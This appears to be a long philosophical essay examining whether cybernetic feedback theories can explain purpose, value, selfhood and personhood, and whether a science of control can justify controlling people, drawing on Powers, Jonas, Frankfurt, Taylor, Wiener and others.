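William Powers, an American physicist and engineer, proposed a richer structure in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). In his hierarchy, which has eleven levels for human beings, only the lowest loops drive the muscles, and the output of each higher loop is a set point for loops beneath it. Cziko gives the example of Mary, who lives in San Francisco and learns that her son is in hospital in New York. Her idea of herself as a good mother is a high-level set point. If she stayed at home, what she saw herself doing would not match that idea, so she adopts the goal of visiting him. This gives her the goal of getting a ticket, then of telephoning the airline, and eventually of tensing certain muscles in her arm. We can explain why she does any of these things by looking one level up, and how she does it by looking one level down.

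Powers programmed a simulated arm which shows that a small hierarchy of this kind can work. Three loops compare the seen positions of the fingertip and a target, and set the joint angles that three lower loops maintain. A seventh loop keeps the figure facing the target. The arm can follow a moving target without calculating the necessary angles and forces in advance.

Cziko also describes a test in which a volunteer holds her arm straight out and agrees to drop it to her side as soon as the experimenter pushes down on her hand. She briefly resists the push, even though she means to move her arm in that direction. The hierarchy predicts this, because the lower loop corrects the push before the higher loop has time to change the set point. But any theory that combines a fast reflex with a slower decision makes the same prediction, so the test doesn't show that there are eleven levels, or that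 people control a goal like being a good mother in the same way as the angle of an elbow.

The regress returns at the top of the hierarchy. Cziko imagines asking why a Mr Smith is walking down the street. Smith is going to buy a newspaper to check share prices, because he wants to accumulate wealth, perhaps to retire at sixty. Eventually the answers run out, and Cziko turns from the individual to the evolution of the species.

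Powers's own answer was closer to Ashby's. He supposed that a separate system monitors bodily variables that have inborn set points. When the variables drift too far from them, the system makes random changes to the hierarchy, which can alter even its highest goals, until the drift lessens. The inborn variables therefore shape Mary's ideal of motherhood, but they can't explain why she has this one, because many other ideals are also compatible with a normal temperature and enough to eat. Much of the explanation would have to come from her upbringing and the people around her.

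### Reward as a shrinking distance

Random changes are a poor way to learn where food is. Reinforcement learning, a theory shared by psychology and computing, describes a better way, in which a learner adjusts its actions to increase a numerical signal called the reward. The theory usually takes the reward as given, but Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from bodily set points.

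They describe the state of an animal's body by a list H of variables h₁ to h_N, such as temperature and glucose level, each with a set point hᵢ*. The drive is the distance of the body from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers m and n control how steeply the drive grows with distance. If eating or warming up changes the body's state by K, the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

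r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If temperature is the only variable and m = n = 1, the drive is the number of degrees from the set point. An animal at 35 degrees with a set point of 37 has a drive of 2. Warming to 36 lowers the drive to 1, so the reward is 2 − 1 = +1. For another animal at 35 degrees with a set point of 35, the same warming raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is 0 − 1 = −1, which is a punishment.

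Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and other choices of m and n reproduce this effect. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance. For an animal with a set point of 37, warming from 35 to 36 gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, while warming from 36 to 37 gives only 1.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that the animal discounts the future, counting a reward for less the later it comes. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that warms from 35 to 37 degrees earns 2, and so does one that takes a dangerous detour, first cooling to 33, losing 2, and then warming to 37, gaining 4. If each one-degree step instead counts for 90 per cent of the one before, the direct route earns 1.9 and the detour only about 0.89.

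Learning can also produce actions before any need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. The fall in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated learner acquired the same response because the response kept its temperature closer to the set point. The theory explains in detail how new aims grow out of old ones, but it assumes the set point of 37°C and doesn't explain it.

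### Goals beyond the body

An inborn set point is a plausible final explanation for goals such as warmth or food, but a less plausible one for becoming a lawyer or climbing a mountain. Researchers write the reward function for a learning machine, but nothing in nature assigns rewards to an animal. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and something in the animal has to make it a reward. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), the Oxford psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed that people acquire new set points for such things as financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that reward is progress towards them. On this view, a student decides to become a lawyer and then studies for her exams because this brings her closer to that goal. She does not search through every possible future for the most rewarding one.

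Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which people ran a virtual zoo. They repeatedly chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned no more than two of each. Their choices reflected both the size of the offers and the current imbalance. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how far a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. This supports the idea that people track their distance from a target along several dimensions. But the experimenters had made balance profitable, so the result concerns how people pursue a goal they have been given.

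Juechems and Summerfield also cite a study that found New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even when customers were plentiful, as if their income had a set point. The economist Henry Farber has since disputed that finding using larger datasets.

The two psychologists admit that their explanation may be circular. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, neither explains the other. They suggest that some goals are means to simpler needs, that others come from friends or advertising, and that the choice is partly arbitrary, but concede that "we do not know how goals are computed".

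The fullest cybernetic theory of values tries to make the circle harmless by widening it. The psychologist Colin DeYoung and the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, both at the University of Minnesota, present it in *Value Fulfillment from a Cybernetic Perspective* (2022). DeYoung's *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (2014) had already described personality as a cybernetic system that, when it works well, allows a person to fulfil their needs. The system includes goals, interpretations of the present situation and strategies for getting from that situation to the goals. Tiberius contributed the idea that valuing something involves more than wanting it. A woman who values friendship is drawn to her friends, feels glad or hurt at how things go between them, and judges friendship worth planning her life around.

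DeYoung and Tiberius define well-being as the fulfilment of values that fit together and suit the person's emotions, motives and judgement. They offer no list of things that are good for everyone. A man might become a surgeon because his father wanted it. He passes every exam, so by the standard of that goal there is no error to correct, yet he dreads work and misses his children. In their theory, his unhappiness counts against the goal itself. He might give up surgery, or keep it and settle for a less demanding post. In *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that people's standards of success for their values vary and can change over time.

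Such a system needs no single highest value, because the surgeon can revise each value in light of the others and of how he feels. The theory also differs from *A Cybernetic Perspective on Psychological Wellness* (Yu, 2026), which makes wellness itself a target by treating it as a set of goal states that people regulate. For DeYoung and Tiberius, well-being lies in successfully pursuing whatever else a person values.

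Values that fit together may still be bad ones. A swindler might enjoy his work, admire cunning and have no desire to be honest. DeYoung and Tiberius can accept that he is doing well, because their theory is about what is good *for* a person, and people sometimes prosper at the expense of others. But then the theory cannot settle which values he ought to have. The surgeon raises a similar difficulty. If he could train himself to stop missing his children, that would remove the conflict as surely as leaving his job would, but most people would think it a much worse solution.

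### What fever and addiction have in common

A set point explains what a system seeks, whether or not the thing is worth seeking. Cziko explains that the body's set point for temperature rises in a fever, so someone whose temperature is already above normal may feel cold, shiver and reach for a blanket. By Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the blanket has become rewarding. The extra heat helps the immune system fight the infection. An infected desert iguana, which cannot warm itself from within, gets the same benefit by moving closer to a lamp.

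Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, also explain drug use by a shift in a set point. In their model, cocaine is rewarding because it rapidly corrects a deviation in the body, but prolonged use slowly moves the set point, and the user then takes more and more. The blanket and the cocaine are both rewarding because each reduces the distance to a set point that has moved. The equation for reward does not distinguish between these shifts, although one helps a person to recover and the other may ruin her life.

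Juechems and Summerfield suggest that in addiction one goal dominates all the others. That is a fair description, but it also fits a mathematician absorbed in a proof for years or a father nursing a sick child.

A cyberneticist can try to tell good set points from bad by a more basic target, such as protecting the body's essential variables. Fever protects them and addiction endangers them, so this test gives the right answer in both cases, but only because nearly everyone already thinks health is worth having. By the same test, something has gone wrong with a firefighter who risks her life for a stranger.

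Another possibility is to look higher in the hierarchy. Many addicts want to be rid of their craving, and in 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used such desires about desires to explain what makes a person's will her own. In Powers's terms, the addict has a high-level goal that a lower loop works against. But Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority merely by being about another desire, and his objection applies to loops as well. A loop is "higher" because it sets another loop's target, which doesn't make its own goal any better. In anorexia, for example, an ideal of thinness overrides hunger, but the patient ought to follow the hunger.

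Evolution cannot settle which goals are worth pursuing either. Natural selection helps to explain both why parents love their children and why people crave more sugar than is good for them, but that shared origin is no reason to treat the two alike. Learning where a goal came from can shake our confidence in it, but a man who realises that an advertisement made him long for a sports car still has to decide whether the car is worth wanting.

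### Ends found along the way

All these theories need a goal to stay fixed long enough for someone to measure progress towards it. The philosopher David Hawkins pointed to activities in which it doesn't. He contrasted design to a fixed goal, where a person knows what she wants and looks for suitable materials, with the opportunistic use of found stones, where she finds a stone first and then sees a use for it. For example, a woman walking on a beach might pick up a flat stone because she likes it, notice that it would make a good doorstop, find several more and end up building a garden step. She could not have been working towards a garden step when she set out, because she did not yet have that goal.

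Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar point about painting in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Each stroke changes the pattern on the canvas, and the new pattern suggests new aims to the painter.

Such cases are a problem for the idea that reward is a reduction in distance. The formula compares the distance before an act with the distance after it, which makes sense only if both are measured from the same set point. Suppose that an animal's set point drops from 37 to 35 while its temperature rises from 35 to 36. The reward is +1 if we use the old set point and −1 if we use the new one. If we measure each distance from the set point in force at the time, the drive falls from 2 to 1 and the reward is +1, even though the animal has moved away from the temperature it now seeks.

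A defender can say that the woman had a higher goal all along, such as making her home more pleasant, and sometimes this will be true. But if the supposed goal is only to do something worthwhile, it can't produce an error until she has some idea of what would be worthwhile. The defender still has to explain how she arrives at that idea.

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review the evidence that people cling to goals they have chosen. They argue that this saves mental effort, protects against distraction and sustains motivation when rewards are far off. These are good reasons for a system to keep its set point for a while, but they don't explain how it should recognise when to change it, and a rule for giving up a goal would need its own standard.

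### Hume's reply

Defenders of cybernetics can answer that reason never supplies final ends for anyone, as David Hume argued in 1751. If you ask a man why he exercises, Hume wrote, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume allowed that reason can remove a desire by exposing a false belief behind it. For example, an explorer may stop looking for the fountain of youth once he learns that it doesn't exist.

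Simon agreed with Hume, and in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he called reason "a gun for hire" that can serve any goals we have, good or bad. If they are right, reasoning cannot justify Mr Smith's last "because", just as feedback cannot justify a thermostat's setting of 20 degrees. In that case, critics have blamed cybernetics for failing to do what no account of reasoning could do.

This is a good defence against the claim that people can reason their way to final ends and machines cannot. But anyone who uses it must concede that an account of goal-seeking gives no grounds for preferring one final end to another, so cybernetics cannot help people choose between them. Simon himself described goals as good or bad, though on his own view he could not have distinguished them by reason alone.

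Hume based moral judgement on sentiment, but he thought people correct their sentiments by considering a character or an action from a general point of view, not only their own. He therefore didn't conclude that all ends are equally good, and a Humean can condemn the swindler however well the swindler's values fit together. A cyberneticist might add this general point of view to the model as another set point. That could explain why people condemn swindlers, but whether they are right to would remain a question for moral philosophy.

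The comparison with the thermostat also assumes that missing a set point can matter to the system that misses it. The thermostat's chain of reasons ends in the position of a dial, but Hume's ends in pain, which is bad for the person who feels it, so he did not have to defend this assumption.

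## Does a feedback system have a self to which things matter?

Missing its set point doesn't matter to a thermostat, and a natural explanation is that a thermostat has no self. However, "self" has weaker and stronger senses, and a feedback system might have a self in one sense but not in others. An oak has a self in the weak sense that it is a unit that grows and repairs its own boundary. A dog is also a subject for whom outcomes are good or bad, since a burnt paw hurts it. The dog's owner is a person who can take a stand on her own desires, as when she is ashamed of shouting at the dog and wants to be more patient.

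### Where the system ends

A thermostat can't warm a room without a furnace, so we might count the furnace as part of the feedback system. The signal also travels through the room's air, and how fast that air cools depends on the walls and windows, so we might count those too. Engineers draw the system's boundary wherever it suits their calculations, and nothing the thermostat does makes one boundary the right one.

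Nahas sees this problem as central to the criticisms of cybernetics made by Jonas and two French philosophers, Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon. In his reconstruction, the cyberneticists could not say where an agent begins, what counts as failure for it, or why artefacts differ from organisms. He traces all three difficulties to their decision to describe behaviour without asking what kind of thing was behaving.

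Jonas looked for the boundary in metabolism. Petrol passes through an engine without becoming part of it, whereas food becomes part of the body that digests it. An organism therefore keeps its form only by continually replacing its own matter. An engine is still an engine without petrol, but an animal that stops metabolizing soon ceases to be an animal. Wiener's whirlpool also keeps its form while its matter changes, but the river maintains it. An organism has to do much of that maintenance itself.

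Simondon drew a related contrast between crystals and living things. A crystal placed in a suitable solution grows at its surface and uses up the conditions for its growth. A living thing keeps forming itself throughout its body and remains able to change further.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea from within the cybernetic tradition. In a 1972 book they called living things autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing". An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network that made them and mark it off as a distinct unit in space. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting away, so they can go on building it. A car factory is not autopoietic, because cars don't build the factory. Nahas relates the idea to Ashby's homeostat, describing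 an autopoietic system as a homeostatic one whose essential variable is its own unity.

In 1974 Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of the process. A catalyst moved around a grid and turned particles of substrate into links, which joined into a chain around it. Substrate could pass through the chain, but the catalyst and loose links could not. Links in the chain sometimes decayed, and loose links trapped inside drifted into the gaps and closed them. In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela reported that the published description had omitted a rule the repairs depended on. The rule stopped loose links near the chain from bonding with one another before they could fill a gap.

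Autopoiesis gives a principled answer to where a system ends, because the system makes its own boundary. This is an advance on drawing the boundary wherever the calculation requires. But nobody feels sorry for the simulated system when its chain breaks permanently and the catalyst escapes. A system can be a unit in its own right without being a subject for whom anything is good or bad.

### What living things need

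Jonas thought that metabolism explains this as well. Unlike a stone, which lasts until something destroys it, a mouse will die if it does nothing. It therefore has needs, and food is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Jonas wrote, in a sentence Nahas quotes, that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal."

A plant's roots usually touch what they feed on, but an animal often has to cross a distance to reach its food. Something besides need has to make it set out and keep going, and Jonas gave this role to emotion. A hungry cat and a well-fed cat may see a mouse equally clearly and be equally able to chase it, but only the hungry cat does, because its desire makes the mouse a goal. Jonas complained that the cyberneticists had described the senses, the limbs and the signals between them, but had left out the appetite that puts them to use.

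An engineer can reproduce this effect of hunger by giving a robot cat a sensor for its battery charge and making it hunt only when the charge is low. Keramati and Gutkin's measure of drive does the same job more exactly. Jonas would have to reply that a real cat also *feels* hungry. This may well be true, but it does not follow from the fact that hunger switches hunting on and off.

His argument about failure is stronger. Suppose a thermostat sticks and holds a room at 28 degrees. A family living there would call it broken, but a tenant who grows orchids might be delighted. The thermostat's physical state is the same in both cases, so whether it has failed depends on who is using it. A patient with purpose tremor who spills his water, however, has failed by his own standard, because he wanted to drink.

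Canguilhem, who had trained in medicine, held that illness exists because people feel sick, not because doctors detect a departure from the average. He described health as the capacity to adopt new norms when circumstances change. For example, a woman who loses the use of her right hand may learn to write with her left and judge her handwriting by a new standard. Machines are more rigid because people design them for particular purposes, and Canguilhem concluded that "there is no machine monster". A badly made clock, unlike a deformed calf, fails only by the standards of the people who wanted it. Machines that learn can now adapt much better than the machines of his time. But Canguilhem also argued that an organism adapts on its own behalf, and a machine does not start to do so just by becoming more flexible.

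Maturana and Varela describe a cell as continually producing itself, but in 1972 they refused to conclude that whatever helps it to do so is good for it. They argued that purposes and functions belong to observers' descriptions, and that nothing in the working of the cell requires them. Nahas takes their refusal as a serious warning. One can identify what is special about the organisation of living things and still explain each thing they do by ordinary causes, without mentioning a goal. Explaining how a cell produces itself therefore does not yet explain purpose or acting on one's own behalf.

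Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) announced a "remarkable and recent convergence" between autopoiesis and Jonas's philosophy. They hoped the two together would take biology beyond Kant, who thought we must judge organisms as though they had purposes but cannot know that they do. According to Nahas, Varela hardly changed the theory of autopoiesis itself, but added Jonas's appeal to lived experience, which is supposed to let us recognise purpose in other living things. Nahas, like Sachs, doubts that this appeal has a place in natural science. He also notes that researchers who tried to build lived experience into their models have tended to produce models as abstract and impersonal as the ones they hoped to replace.

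Di Paolo proposed a different improvement in 2005, because autopoiesis is all or nothing. A starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it falls apart, so by that definition nothing short of death is worse for it. He added a condition called adaptivity, which requires the system to detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and to act before it reaches them. A bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar. Adaptivity allows conditions to be better or worse for the system without relying on the biologist's own feelings.

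But something can be bad for a creature without mattering *to* it. A patient under a general anaesthetic still metabolizes, and a fall in his blood oxygen is bad for him, although he feels nothing. Need and adaptivity explain how things can be bad for an organism, but they don't establish whether it has a self to which those things matter. Jonas answered that all life has some degree of inwardness, however faint. His evidence was our own case, which supports the claim well for dogs but poorly for bacteria.

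His emphasis on survival is also too narrow. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die, which would be a mistake if survival were an organism's only goal.

### Machines with something to lose

If needs come from having a body that can fall apart, one might try giving a machine such a body. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed this in a 2019 article on homeostasis and soft robotics. They observed that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which raises the question of whose goals these are. They suggested building robots out of soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut or a strain would register throughout the body, and giving them the overriding aim of keeping that body in working order. Damasio had long argued that feelings in animals are the mental expression of how well the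 body is doing. A robot that monitored its own condition might have something equivalent to a feeling, and a reason of its own to prefer some actions to others.

Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a simple version in software in 2022. They trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. Some of the images raised the rate at which the network's units learned and others lowered it, so the network's responses to the pictures affected how well it could go on working. An ordinary network's inputs have no such effect on its machinery. The researchers then kept changing which label was correct for which picture. The vulnerable network adapted to these changes better than a conventional one, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came quickly.

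The experiment shows that putting a learner at risk can make it more adaptable. It is much weaker evidence that the network cared what happened to it. Its "need" was a number that the researchers had connected to its learning rate, and they could have reversed the connection. They could also have saved a copy and restored it after a disaster. An organism has no backup. It survives only through its own activity, and Jonas thought this gave it a stake in its own existence. A robot made of soft material is closer to an organism, but its material still comes from a factory rather than from its own activity.

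None of this rules out a machine that would meet Jonas's standard. If a machine made and replaced its own parts from materials around it, he would have no good reason to deny that it had needs. He could object only that it was no longer what he had meant by a machine. We could still doubt whether anything mattered *to* it, as we can with the bacterium.

### Wanting to want something else

Frankfurt used second-order desires, or desires about desires, to distinguish persons from the many animals that simply want things. He gave the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to make him take it. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, which he thought was essential to being a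 person.

Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and an adult could be one too. He imagined two addicts with equally strong cravings and wishes to stop. One hates his craving and wants his wish to stop to win. The other is a wanton, who does whatever his stronger desire makes him do. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires prevails.

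A cyberneticist can model this structure rather well. Take a smoker who wants to give up. A higher loop monitors which of her desires is guiding her behaviour and compares it with the desire she wants to be guided by. When the loop detects a difference, it leads her to throw away her cigarettes and ask her friends not to offer her any. In an unwilling addict, the loop keeps detecting the difference but is too weak to correct it, while a wanton has no such loop. The loop controls the person's own motivation, so it does more than the hierarchies of set points that only pass targets down to the muscles.

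The model also fits things that nobody takes for a person, such as a laptop's operating system. The system monitors which programs are using the processor, compares this with a list of priorities, and suspends a program that takes too much. In effect, it regulates which "motive" controls the machine. The programs are surely not real desires, but then the higher loop makes something a person only if the lower loops already belong to a subject who wants things. Frankfurt's structure needs the kind of self that Jonas was trying to explain, and can't replace it.

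### What is cowardly and what is merely costly

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor of the 1950 exchange) thought something was still missing. In *The Concept of a Person* (1985), he wrote that a person must have a point of view of his own and be someone "who can be addressed, and who can reply". He contrasted two accounts of what makes this possible.

One view is that people are efficient planners. They want food, safety and company much as other animals do, but they can represent their situation more clearly, consider more options and look further ahead. On this view, people differ from animals in performance, and a machine that performed as well as people would have everything that counts.

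Taylor distinguishes agents of any kind by the fact that things have significance for them. A wolf matters to a deer in a way that nothing matters to a thermostat. Some things also matter to people in ways they could not matter to a deer, even one that was better at planning. People can be ashamed, or see a task as beneath their dignity, and these concerns are new ends rather than means to the old ends of food and safety.

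Taylor calls the capacity behind them strong evaluation. In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Meijer (2018) explains that Taylor arrived at it by dividing Frankfurt's idea in two. Someone who chooses vanilla ice cream over strawberry evaluates her desires weakly, since she only asks which she feels like. In strong evaluation, she asks which desires are worthy of her and judges them by standards she doesn't think her own wishes created.

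Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, her junior colleague gets the blame, and she is tempted to say nothing. She might decide to own up because the hospital will probably find out, which would be worse for her in the end. That reason disappears if she learns that the records have been lost. But she might also decide to own up because keeping quiet would be cowardly, and losing the records makes no difference to that. If she only wanted to avoid discomfort, a pill that took away her guilt would solve her problem. If she thinks silence is cowardly, the pill would make matters worse, because she would still be a coward but would no longer feel guilty about it. For the same reason, it would be wrong for the unhappy surgeon to train himself to stop missing his children.

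A cyberneticist can model the nurse as having a high-level set point for courage. Staying silent produces an error, and owning up removes it. This predicts what she does, and adding a loop that protects the set point would predict that she refuses the pill. It is harder to model her wondering whether she has understood courage properly. She might suspect that owning up now would hurt the patient's family without helping her colleague, and that she only wants to confess so that she can feel brave. If she changes her mind, she will think she was wrong before, but a system whose set point has moved was not wrong at the earlier setting.

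The defender can say that her values are adjusting to one another, as in DeYoung and Tiberius's theory, and that this adjustment feels like discovery. This is coherent, and Hume might have been sympathetic to it. But it is a position about whether there is anything for moral judgements to get right, and nothing in the study of feedback supports it over its rivals. Taylor thought there was something to get right. Meijer points out that this claim about the objectivity of the good goes beyond Taylor's claim about what people are like. One can accept that people inescapably judge their desires by standards of worth and still doubt that those standards exist independently of people.

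Even the claim about people may be too strong. The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected in 1990 that a person can lead a decent life and have a firm identity without much of this kind of reflection. Taylor can reply that strong evaluation need not involve reflection, and that it shows in what people find disgusting or admirable. That reply makes strong evaluation more widespread but harder to distinguish from strong feeling.

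Taylor also argued that no theory modelled on natural science could account for such a being. Jonathan Lear, reviewing Taylor's essays in the London Review of Books in 1985, explained the argument using the example of shame. A man may feel ashamed of his accent when there is nothing shameful about it, or betray a friend and feel no shame, so being shameful is not the same as causing a feeling of shame. Yet no situation would be shameful if no one could feel shame. Taylor thought science could not account for such a property, because it aims to describe things as they are apart from human experience.

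Lear was not convinced by Taylor's argument, because colours also depend on observers and scientists can still explain why people see them. A complete account of the world would have to include observers and their points of view, and it might describe shame from a perspective other than that of someone who feels it. Lear admitted that no one knew what such an account would look like, but he did not think Taylor had shown it to be impossible. His reply doesn't save the 1943 paper, whose method left out points of view, but it leaves room for a later theory that includes them.

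In *Personhood as strongly valued*, Laitinen (2008) defends Taylor's view and concludes that machines could become persons only by first becoming living beings. This follows if only living things can have concerns, but that is Jonas's thesis, and Laitinen does not establish it any more firmly.

### The theorist's own reasons

Jonas also argued that the cyberneticist explains everyone else by causes but himself by reasons. He explains other people's behavior in terms of signals and loops, but if someone asks why he believes in cybernetics, he will answer that the evidence supports it. Rosenblueth and Wiener had said in 1950 that people do not differ from machines *as objects of scientific inquiry*, but Jonas was asking about the people who conduct the inquiry.

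A belief can be caused by feedback and still be held for a good reason. In its boldest form, the argument is that cybernetics refutes itself, because if feedback causes all beliefs, it also causes the belief in cybernetics, and so nobody holds that belief for a good reason. But suppose a geologist drips acid on a rock, sees it fizz and concludes that it is limestone. A physiologist could in principle trace the causes from the light reaching her eyes to the words she writes in her notebook. The fizzing would still be good evidence, and the causal story would help explain how she came to respond to it. Her belief would be discredited if it came from something like a bribe or a blow to the head, which would have produced it whether or not the rock was limestone. Feedback is a promising cause of belief because a scientist who corrects her opinions when her predictions fail is more likely to end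 up with true ones.

Kenneth Sayre, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, gave the fullest version of this defence in *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1976). He argued that information, in the mathematical sense, is more basic than mind or matter, and that mental and physical events are both patterns of it. Evolution adapts a species to its surroundings over many generations, and learning adapts an individual within a lifetime. Sayre treated perception and thought as still faster ways of adapting, and he extended the account to language and reason. On his view, cyberneticists can include themselves in what they explain, because they are part of nature and their theories are another way for an organism to fit its behaviour to the world.

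Nahas describes how, in 1968, the anthropologist Margaret Mead urged the new American Society for Cybernetics to organise itself on cybernetic principles. Mead and the physicist Heinz von Foerster founded the movement that followed, which studied observers as well as the systems they observe. Its members never worked out a new theory of purpose to replace the one from 1943.

A more modest version of Jonas's argument survives all this. The geologist revises her opinions when they don't fit the evidence, while a propagandist revises his when they don't please the crowd, and he may do it just as quickly and with as little remaining error. To say that only she has good reasons for her opinions, we have to hold that beliefs ought to fit the evidence. The cyberneticist relies on this standard whenever he asks others to accept his theory, but a description of how the two feedback loops work does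 not provide it.

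## Can a science of control say why people should be controlled?

Anyone who understands how people respond to signals can try to steer them by choosing the signals. Père Dubarle, the friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, imagined a government using machines to do this. Wiener quoted the review at length and replied to it in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

### The machine for governing

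Dubarle's machine would gather information about production, markets and average human psychology, predict how events were likely to develop, and find the most favourable decision for the state. He thought the anti-aircraft predictor and the chess-playing machine made this conceivable. The state would become the best-informed player in every game its citizens played, and could, without violence, offer any citizen a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

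He doubted that the machine would arrive soon, because human affairs are like a game whose rules change as people play it. His example was the 1948 American election, in which the Gallup Poll had predicted that Truman would lose. Suppose 52 per cent of voters favour a candidate, but some of her supporters stay at home when a poll makes her victory look safe. If she receives 60 − 0.2p per cent of the vote after a published forecast of p per cent, a forecast of 52 leaves her with 49.6 per cent, and she loses.

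Pollsters can still publish a correct forecast. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if the vote varies with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true when published. Here it is 50, because 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 50. To find such a forecast, the pollster has to know how voters will react. And when voters flock to a likely winner, several forecasts might each come true if published. The pollster then has to pick one, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer a forecast that elects this candidate over one that elects her opponent.

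Dubarle saw only two conditions that could make such predictions stable. Most people might be so ignorant that a skilled player could exploit them, perhaps after finding a way to paralyse their consciousness, or they might have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. A tyranny could meet either condition. Dubarle feared a world state in which the masses' "statistical happiness" depended on deliberate injustice, and he called it "a world worse than hell for every clear mind".

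Wiener replied that the machine was too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The danger was that some people would use it to increase their control over the rest, or that politicians would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived mechanically. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where groups of men made policy like parts of a machine. He took some comfort from the limits of the machines of his time, which could not yet allow for the variety of human behaviour and so could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another. Those limits did not reduce the danger from the machines' users.

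He agreed with Dubarle that cybernetics needed anthropologists and philosophers. Scientists, he wrote, must know man's nature and built-in purposes, and also "why we wish to control him". An anthropologist might discover that the people of some valley care more about their land than about money. A government could use this to leave them in peace or to find the threat that would frighten them most.

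A theory of steering cannot be used to decide which goals people should be steered toward. Suppose a ministry measures public support for a war every month and adjusts its broadcasts so that the gap between actual support and its target halves each time. If support starts at 40 per cent and the target is 80, it rises to 60, 70 and then 75. If the target is zero, it falls to 20, 10 and then 5. The ministry uses the same measurements and the same rule in both cases, so its success in raising support does not show that support should rise.

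Plato noticed this limit in steering, the craft that gave cybernetics its name. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates describes a steersman who brings a family safely from Egypt for two drachmas and then walks modestly beside his ship. He knows that he has saved their lives, but not whether they are better off for it. The passengers had at least chosen to make the voyage, and consent often makes control acceptable. Protection can also justify it, as when a father drags his small daughter out of the road. Control is often justified, then, but a theory of how to steer doesn't explain why consent or a child's safety should justify it.

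Ballistics gives no reason to fire either, but it describes only shells. Cybernetics was meant to describe the gunner as well, and the minister who gives him his orders. A full description of the minister would include the reasons he acts on, but it would not show that those reasons were good.

### The enemy pilot and the commander

Wiener's model of a person came out of war work whose purpose nobody had to question. On 20 September 1940, when Britain was under constant air attack, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his help (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Over the next few years he worked on the anti-aircraft predictor. A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so gunners have to aim at where the plane will be, while the pilot tries to evade them. The historian Galison explains in an interview that the predictor's success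 depended partly on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*).

Wiener imagined the pilot as a man who steers by feedback while struggling with the lag of a heavy aircraft. In the laboratory, he and Bigelow had people chase a moving spot of light with a second light, using deliberately sluggish controls, and looked for patterns in their errors. The predictor never became a working weapon, but Wiener soon applied the same model to the gunner on the ground, and eventually to anyone reaching for a pencil.

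A convinced Nazi and a frightened conscript might fly the same path, and an anti-aircraft gunner needed to predict only the path. The reason for shooting was to stop the bombing. Galison concluded that Wiener's picture of human beings extended this wartime duel to people in general. But a government that applies the same model to its voters can't justify steering them as a defense against bombing, so it needs some other reason.

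A theory's military origin doesn't show that the theory is false or fit only for war. Wiener also worked on a glove that would let deaf people feel speech by splitting the sound into five frequency bands and sending one to each finger and the thumb. He described an artificial lung timed by the patient's own weakened breathing muscles, in the hope that they would recover. The patient would control this machine, and his wish to breathe is the reason for building it.

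Jonas thought that the theory itself, not only its history, put the theorist in a commander's position. A commander who orders a gunner to fire needs to know that the order arrived and that the gun went off. It doesn't matter to him whether the gunner acted from loyalty, fear or hatred, as long as he fired. In Jonas's view, the cyberneticist sees people the same way, as subordinates whose motives do not count.

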